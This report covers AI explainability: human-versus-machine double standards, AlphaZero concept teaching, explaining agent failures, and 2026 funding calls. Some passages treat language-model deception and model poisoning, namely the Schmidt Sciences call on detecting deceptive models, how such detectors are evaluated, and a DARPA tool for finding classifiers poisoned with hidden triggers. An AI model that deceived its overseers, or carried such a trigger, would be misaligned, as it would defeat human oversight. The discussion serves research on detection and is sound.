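John Zerilli and colleagues make a related objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). They argue that we accept a judge's reasons without asking for a record of her brain activity, although she has no access to most of the processes that produced her decision, so it is unfair to demand a full account of the computation from a machine. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice strengthen this argument,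 because they show that people can sincerely give false reasons.

Laws differ on whether decisions made by people and by programs require the same explanation. American rules on notices for refused credit treat both alike. The GDPR's requirement to explain automated decisions, however, would not apply to a European bank clerk who refused an applicant without a program's help.

A double standard can be reasonable when the cases differ, as people and programs do. A careless loan officer harms only her own applicants, but a faulty program can make the same mistake at every branch on the same day. Applicants can ask for a second officer, who will probably have different blind spots, while a second copy of the program has the same ones. A judge's reasons are also subject to rules of evidence and review by a court of appeal. Cinà and colleagues add that tolerating unexplained medical treatments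 does not make them desirable.

Machines are also easier to test than people, so asking for more evidence about a program is realistic. Zerilli and colleagues are still right that a complete account of the computation is the wrong thing to ask for, since most people could not use it. The comparison with people supports asking for reasons someone can act on, and then checking those reasons more strictly than we could check a person's.

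### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Some computations may have no explanation that is both short and accurate, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected. Others may rely on concepts that people do not have. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because people have studied it for centuries and programs still play it far better than people do.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have, and then tried to teach them to people.

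They began with pairs of move sequences: the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position and a worse one that it had considered. They then searched for a direction in activation space that was at least as strongly present at every step of the preferred sequence as of the worse one:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

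Here $v$ is the direction, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the worse sequence. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, keeps the direction simple. The inequality reverses for a concept that the preferred sequence avoids. The researchers kept only concepts that helped another AI program play such positions and that contained information missing from human games.

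Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint of the study gives their scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to one extra correct answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another on the same concept afterwards. On the other hand, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's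 move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure.

The study is good evidence that people can learn unfamiliar knowledge from a model. It does not show that all of a model's knowledge can be taught, because the researchers deliberately selected teachable concepts and their pupils were among the best players alive. They also did not produce an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues say that it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, and their label for one, roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", would teach a beginner almost nothing. The grandmasters learned from examples, which a person who has been refused a loan cannot be expected to do.

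### Explaining a long series of actions

One of the puzzles also shows why a plan needs a different kind of explanation from a single output. The grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The detour, which looks pointless by itself, lured the pawn forward and weakened the black king's position. In one line of play, this let White come out ahead by giving up the queen four moves later, a sacrifice that loses without the detour.

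An attribution for the bishop move could list the squares and pieces that mattered and still not explain the move, because its purpose depended on moves that had not yet happened. Schut and colleagues note that what a system does at one moment may depend on what it did before and on a goal it will reach only later. An explanation of the move must say what the plan was, which alternative it beat, and what the opponent was expected to do.

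The same applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks through many successive actions. Suppose an agent handles Alice's application in 200 steps and looks up the wrong person's credit record at step 12. Each later step may follow sensibly from the one before, so a faithful explanation of the final refusal would correctly cite a bad credit record. Alice needs an explanation that identifies the error at step 12. Producing one is harder than explaining 200 separate outputs, because the agent's path depends on random choices and on what other software sends back. Google DeepMind lists such interactions among the reasons why complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, and reports that most existing interpretability methods do not work well on agents and long chains of thought.

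The basic check still works in principle. An investigator can return the agent to step 12, give it the right record, and let it continue. Because the agent may take a different path each time, she would have to repeat the check often enough to see whether the refusals become rarer. She would also have to do this for any other step she suspects.

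## Which research gaps are funders trying to close?

Public agencies and foundations are now offering money to solve several problems, including how to trace an AI agent's failure to the step that caused it. Their 2026 calls for proposals mostly support new technical methods and ways of checking them. They put much less emphasis on whether the resulting explanations help anyone, a question that was central to an earlier American programme.

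### What DARPA wanted from explainable AI

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called Explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes its aim as AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Slides from a 2016 briefing for bidders, which DARPA (2025) keeps online, define the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. One example would be an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity. A good explanation should let such a user say "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred".

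DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme included psychology from the start. According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software, XAI had three parts: building explainable models and the interfaces that present explanations, studying the psychology of explanation, and testing the results. Eleven teams built systems and one worked on the psychology.

DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the XAI programme in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a planned $26.1 million in 2020, or about $62 million for three of the programme's years. Only fiscal year 2018 had ended when DARPA published the figures, so the amounts for 2019 and 2020 are intended spending. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the programme's eleven teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million.

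In the same budget document, DARPA promised a computational model of explanation, software that would predict how well an explanation would work. It planned to demonstrate such predictions in 2019 and improve them in 2020. The psychology team never managed to build the model, but it produced descriptive accounts of how people use explanations, which helped the other teams design their experiments. If researchers can't predict from theory whether an explanation will help its readers, they have to test it on people.

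### What the programme achieved

Some of XAI's clearest successes helped developers rather than the end users it was meant for. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes a technique called Guided Zoom. It uses an explanation algorithm to find the evidence behind an image classifier's prediction, compares this with the evidence the classifier used in training, and corrects some of the mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and by 1.4 percentage points each on pictures of dogs and aircraft. These gains don't depend on anyone reading an explanation. The programme had started from the assumption that more explainable models tend to be less accurate, but results like this led its managers to think explainability can sometimes improve accuracy.

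Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that they make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the available automated detectors.

The results for end users were more mixed. In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them why an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer more accurately than whether the lung had collapsed. They had evidently learned something about the algorithm, but patients need them to diagnose the lung correctly.

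About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online marketplace. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. All three findings fit the experiments with mazes and apartment prices.

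Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. This is harder to reconcile with Bansal's study, in which explanations made people do worse on two of three tasks when the AI was wrong. Turek gives no figures, and the only report he cites for these findings dates from May 2019, after the programme's first phase. The finding may hold for some tasks, but it is not a good reason to expect explanations to protect people from an AI's mistakes.

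*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) is an unusually frank account of the Charles River team's difficulties. Participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the helpers' explanations as well. The researchers found it hard to explain a very technical system to people who weren't developers, and had to overcome "impressively wrong" ideas about how the AI worked. People with more accurate ideas worked better with it. Practice may account for part of any improvement, since the explanations came last.

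DARPA had planned to test every team's system on one of two common problems, but instead let the teams work on a wide variety of tasks. This showed that explanation methods could be applied in many fields, but made it hard to tell which method worked best. When the programme ended, its managers concluded that the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation is effective.

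### UKRI's call for risky ideas

*Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a call from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funding body, offers up to £10 million over two years for projects on explainable AI. A project may cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI will pay 80%, or £482,000. If every project received the maximum, the money would pay for about 20, each receiving less than a tenth of what Charles River's contract was worth.

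UKRI wants speculative research that could greatly improve the explainability of future systems, and accepts that much of it will fail. It doesn't expect a new model or a company within two years. The scope includes counterfactuals, mechanistic interpretability, chains of thought, models designed to be readable, ways of communicating how uncertain an output is, and how different audiences understand explanations.

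The applicants will review one another's proposals. Each proposal gets up to eight reviews, which determine its ranking, and no expert panel meets afterwards. This should be quick, but it could disadvantage unusual proposals. If most applicants are computer scientists, a proposal that includes a careful experiment on patients or loan officers may have few reviewers who have run one.

### AI Forge and the danger of fluent explanations

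DARPA returned to the subject in 2026 with AI Forge, a programme it developed with the US National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams published in June, sets out five challenges in interpretability:

1. Turn causal findings about a model's internals into tests that let operators predict, explain and audit its behaviour.
2. Find the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
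3. Automate explanations for different kinds of user, and keep checking that they are true.
4. Make an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and memory traceable.
5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even where they know more than human experts.

The fifth is mostly about checking scientific results and only partly about explanation. The third is the most relevant to explanations in ordinary words. In it, DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. In its 2019 budget document, DARPA complained that explanations were too detailed, at the wrong level of abstraction or meaningless to users. Language models have made readable explanations much easier to produce, so the main difficulty now is checking whether they are true.

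DARPA agreed these challenges with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies at a workshop in January 2026. The participants' needs may differ from the public's, since a military operator can ask a commander or technical staff about a system's advice, while Alice has only a letter from her bank.

### Schmidt Sciences and the test against simpler methods

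Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals, due in May 2026, for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. It defines deception as a contradiction between a model's outputs or actions and what it internally represents as true or best.

Schmidt's most important condition is that new tools must outperform methods that have no access to a model's weights. If a tool that reads activations catches 90 of 100 deceptive answers, but another language model catches 89 by reading only the conversation, access to the activations has added almost nothing. Two earlier results show why the condition matters. A simple probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted behaviour no better with a natural language autoencoder than without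 one. The probe also reads activations, however, so it could itself meet the condition, which does not require elaborate tools to outperform simpler ones that also look inside the model.

Schmidt Sciences also welcomes negative results showing that ordinary further training consistently works better than steering a model through its internals. This is valuable because researchers who have spent years on a method have little incentive to publish evidence that a simpler one works better.

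Deception detectors are hard to evaluate because of how deception is defined. To score one, researchers need to know what the model represents as true, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. They can test it on facts or goals planted in a model, but this has the same weakness as testing a scan on planted faults.

### European programmes

The European Union offered €15 million for research on "Explainable and Robust AI" and received 131 proposals. Split equally, the money would have come to about €115,000 each, far too little for a typical European project involving several institutions, so most proposals must have gone unfunded. Many researchers want to do this work, though the number of proposals doesn't measure the quality of their ideas.

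The EU also paid for NL4XAI, a network that trained doctoral researchers to build systems that explain AI in natural language. Such training may matter as much as any single project, because building these systems requires understanding both machine learning and how people use language.

### Money announced and money spent

A funding announcement shows which gaps the funder considers important, but it isn't evidence of progress on them. The American and British programmes are at very different stages.

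| Programme | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | About $62 million budgeted for 2018–2020 | Ended in 2021, with published results |
| UKRI call | Up to £10 million in total | Still needed approval of its business case when it opened; projects start on 1 February 2027 |
| AI Forge | No published sum in its guide or on its programme page | Nearly 130 responses to a request for information |
| Schmidt Sciences call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Decisions due in summer 2026 |

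The 130 responses to AI Forge are expressions of interest, not funded projects. DARPA says that a forum of companies, universities and government bodies, still to be established, will choose and pay for the research, with a nonprofit to administer it. Schmidt Sciences says it may invest much more if its pilot shows signs of meaningful progress.

UKRI's projects can't produce results before 2027, and the teams' first annual reports will be due around the start of 2028. Models will probably have changed a lot by then. A method that works only on one model's internals could be out of date before the project's final report, which is a good reason to fund model-independent ways of testing explanations.

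### The gaps and what would close them

Funders describe their goals in general terms in their calls and rarely specify what result would count as success. The last column of this table gives a suggested success criterion for each gap.

| Gap | Level | Who names it | Result that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims at scale | Technical | AI Forge; UKRI lists mechanistic interpretability | Researchers correctly predict the effects of interventions on a large model for most prompts in a random sample |
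| Verified translation into words | Both | AI Forge | Each claim about the model's processing has passed an intervention test, and the error rate is known |
| Explanations fitted to roles | Natural language | AI Forge and UKRI | Each audience does its own task better with its own version, and the versions don't contradict each other |
| Explanation of agents | Both | AI Forge; UKRI lists tool use and interactions between models | The method finds the step that caused a failure, and correcting that step makes the failure rarer |
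| Measurement | Both | AI Forge and Schmidt Sciences | Independent teams compare methods on shared tests with known answers, including simple alternatives |
| Effects on readers | Natural language | UKRI, as one question among several | In randomised trials, people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often |

The random sample in the first row matters because researchers tend to publish the cases they understand. Most attribution graphs did not give satisfying insight, so a collection of successful examples is weak evidence that the method will work on a new prompt.

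Verified translation may require a lot of computation. Most of the specific details in descriptions by natural language autoencoders are false, so software would have to check claims one at a time. If an explanation makes ten claims and each needs 20 runs of the model to rule out chance, checking the explanation takes 200 runs. A bank could justify that much computation for a disputed loan but not for every chatbot reply. Kamalov's reports on dementia risk show that such checking can work in a simpler case.

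Explanations tailored to different roles can contradict each other. Suppose software gives the developer one reason for Alice's refusal, a zero in "months at address", and gives Alice another, her income. Both might be satisfied without knowing that the accounts conflict. The software should therefore produce every version from one tested account of the decision and leave out detail without changing the reason.

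For agents, the test could be to rerun a suspect step. If the agent refused Alice in 18 of 20 runs with the wrong credit record and in 3 of 20 with the right one, the record would explain most of the refusals. The hard part is finding step 12 among 200 steps. AI Forge's second challenge is to develop ways of doing this without access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its agent from another company will usually lack.

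### Who pays to study readers?

UKRI won't fund applications that consist mostly of non-technical research, and gives purely social, legal, policy or ethical studies as examples. Suppose a psychologist wants to test five existing explanation methods with 500 loan officers to see which helps the officers catch mistakes. She would build no new technology, so UKRI would probably reject the project. A computer scientist who built a sixth method and spent a third of the grant testing it on loan officers could still qualify. The rule therefore leaves more room for user studies than for independent comparisons, so the inventors of a method are likely to be the ones who test it.

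Schmidt Sciences excludes work on improving human–AI collaboration through transparent reasoning unless the project also assesses deceptive behaviour. But in the same call, it invites research on more truthful AI in human–AI teams and on dashboards that show users how truthful a model is being. A trial of whether doctors reject more bad advice when a dashboard flags it would seem to fit, but the psychologist's comparison would seem to fit only if she added a measure of deception.

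Both exclusions are defensible. A small programme can achieve more by concentrating on one problem, and Schmidt Sciences directs some related topics to a separate call on trustworthy AI. It may also seem wasteful to test explanations on thousands of people before anyone knows whether the explanations are true.

The defence is stronger for Schmidt Sciences, which set out to study deception, than for UKRI, which set out to improve explainability. Explainability depends partly on the reader, so UKRI needs evidence about people to tell whether its projects have succeeded. Studies of readers also can't always wait until the technical work is finished. The maze experiments showed that the same information can help in one form and not in another, and a team that learned this only at the end of its grant might have spent two years working on the wrong form.

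Some evidence suggests that research on readers was already scarce before the current funding calls. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that researchers had evaluated only 20% of explanation methods in user studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 papers that did involve people, found that they drew on hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences. Neither finding shows that a lack of money was the cause. Other possible causes are that user studies are slow and that computer scientists can often publish a new method without one.

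Some funders support this work directly. Since 2021, the German Research Foundation has funded TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. Its linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists study explanation as a conversation in which the recipient helps shape the explanation. A conversation is closer to what Alice would want than a fixed letter, because she could reply that she has lived at her address for six years.

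The three American and British calls of 2026 do seem to give too little support to research on readers. Each allows user studies, but none clearly requires one or has an obvious place for the psychologist's independent comparison. XAI's managers had concluded that the most effective teams combined computer science with psychology or the study of how people use computers. UKRI could act on that lesson without dropping its exclusion by setting aside £1 million of its £10 million for independent researchers to test the funded methods on the people they are meant for and compare them with something as simple as a confidence score.
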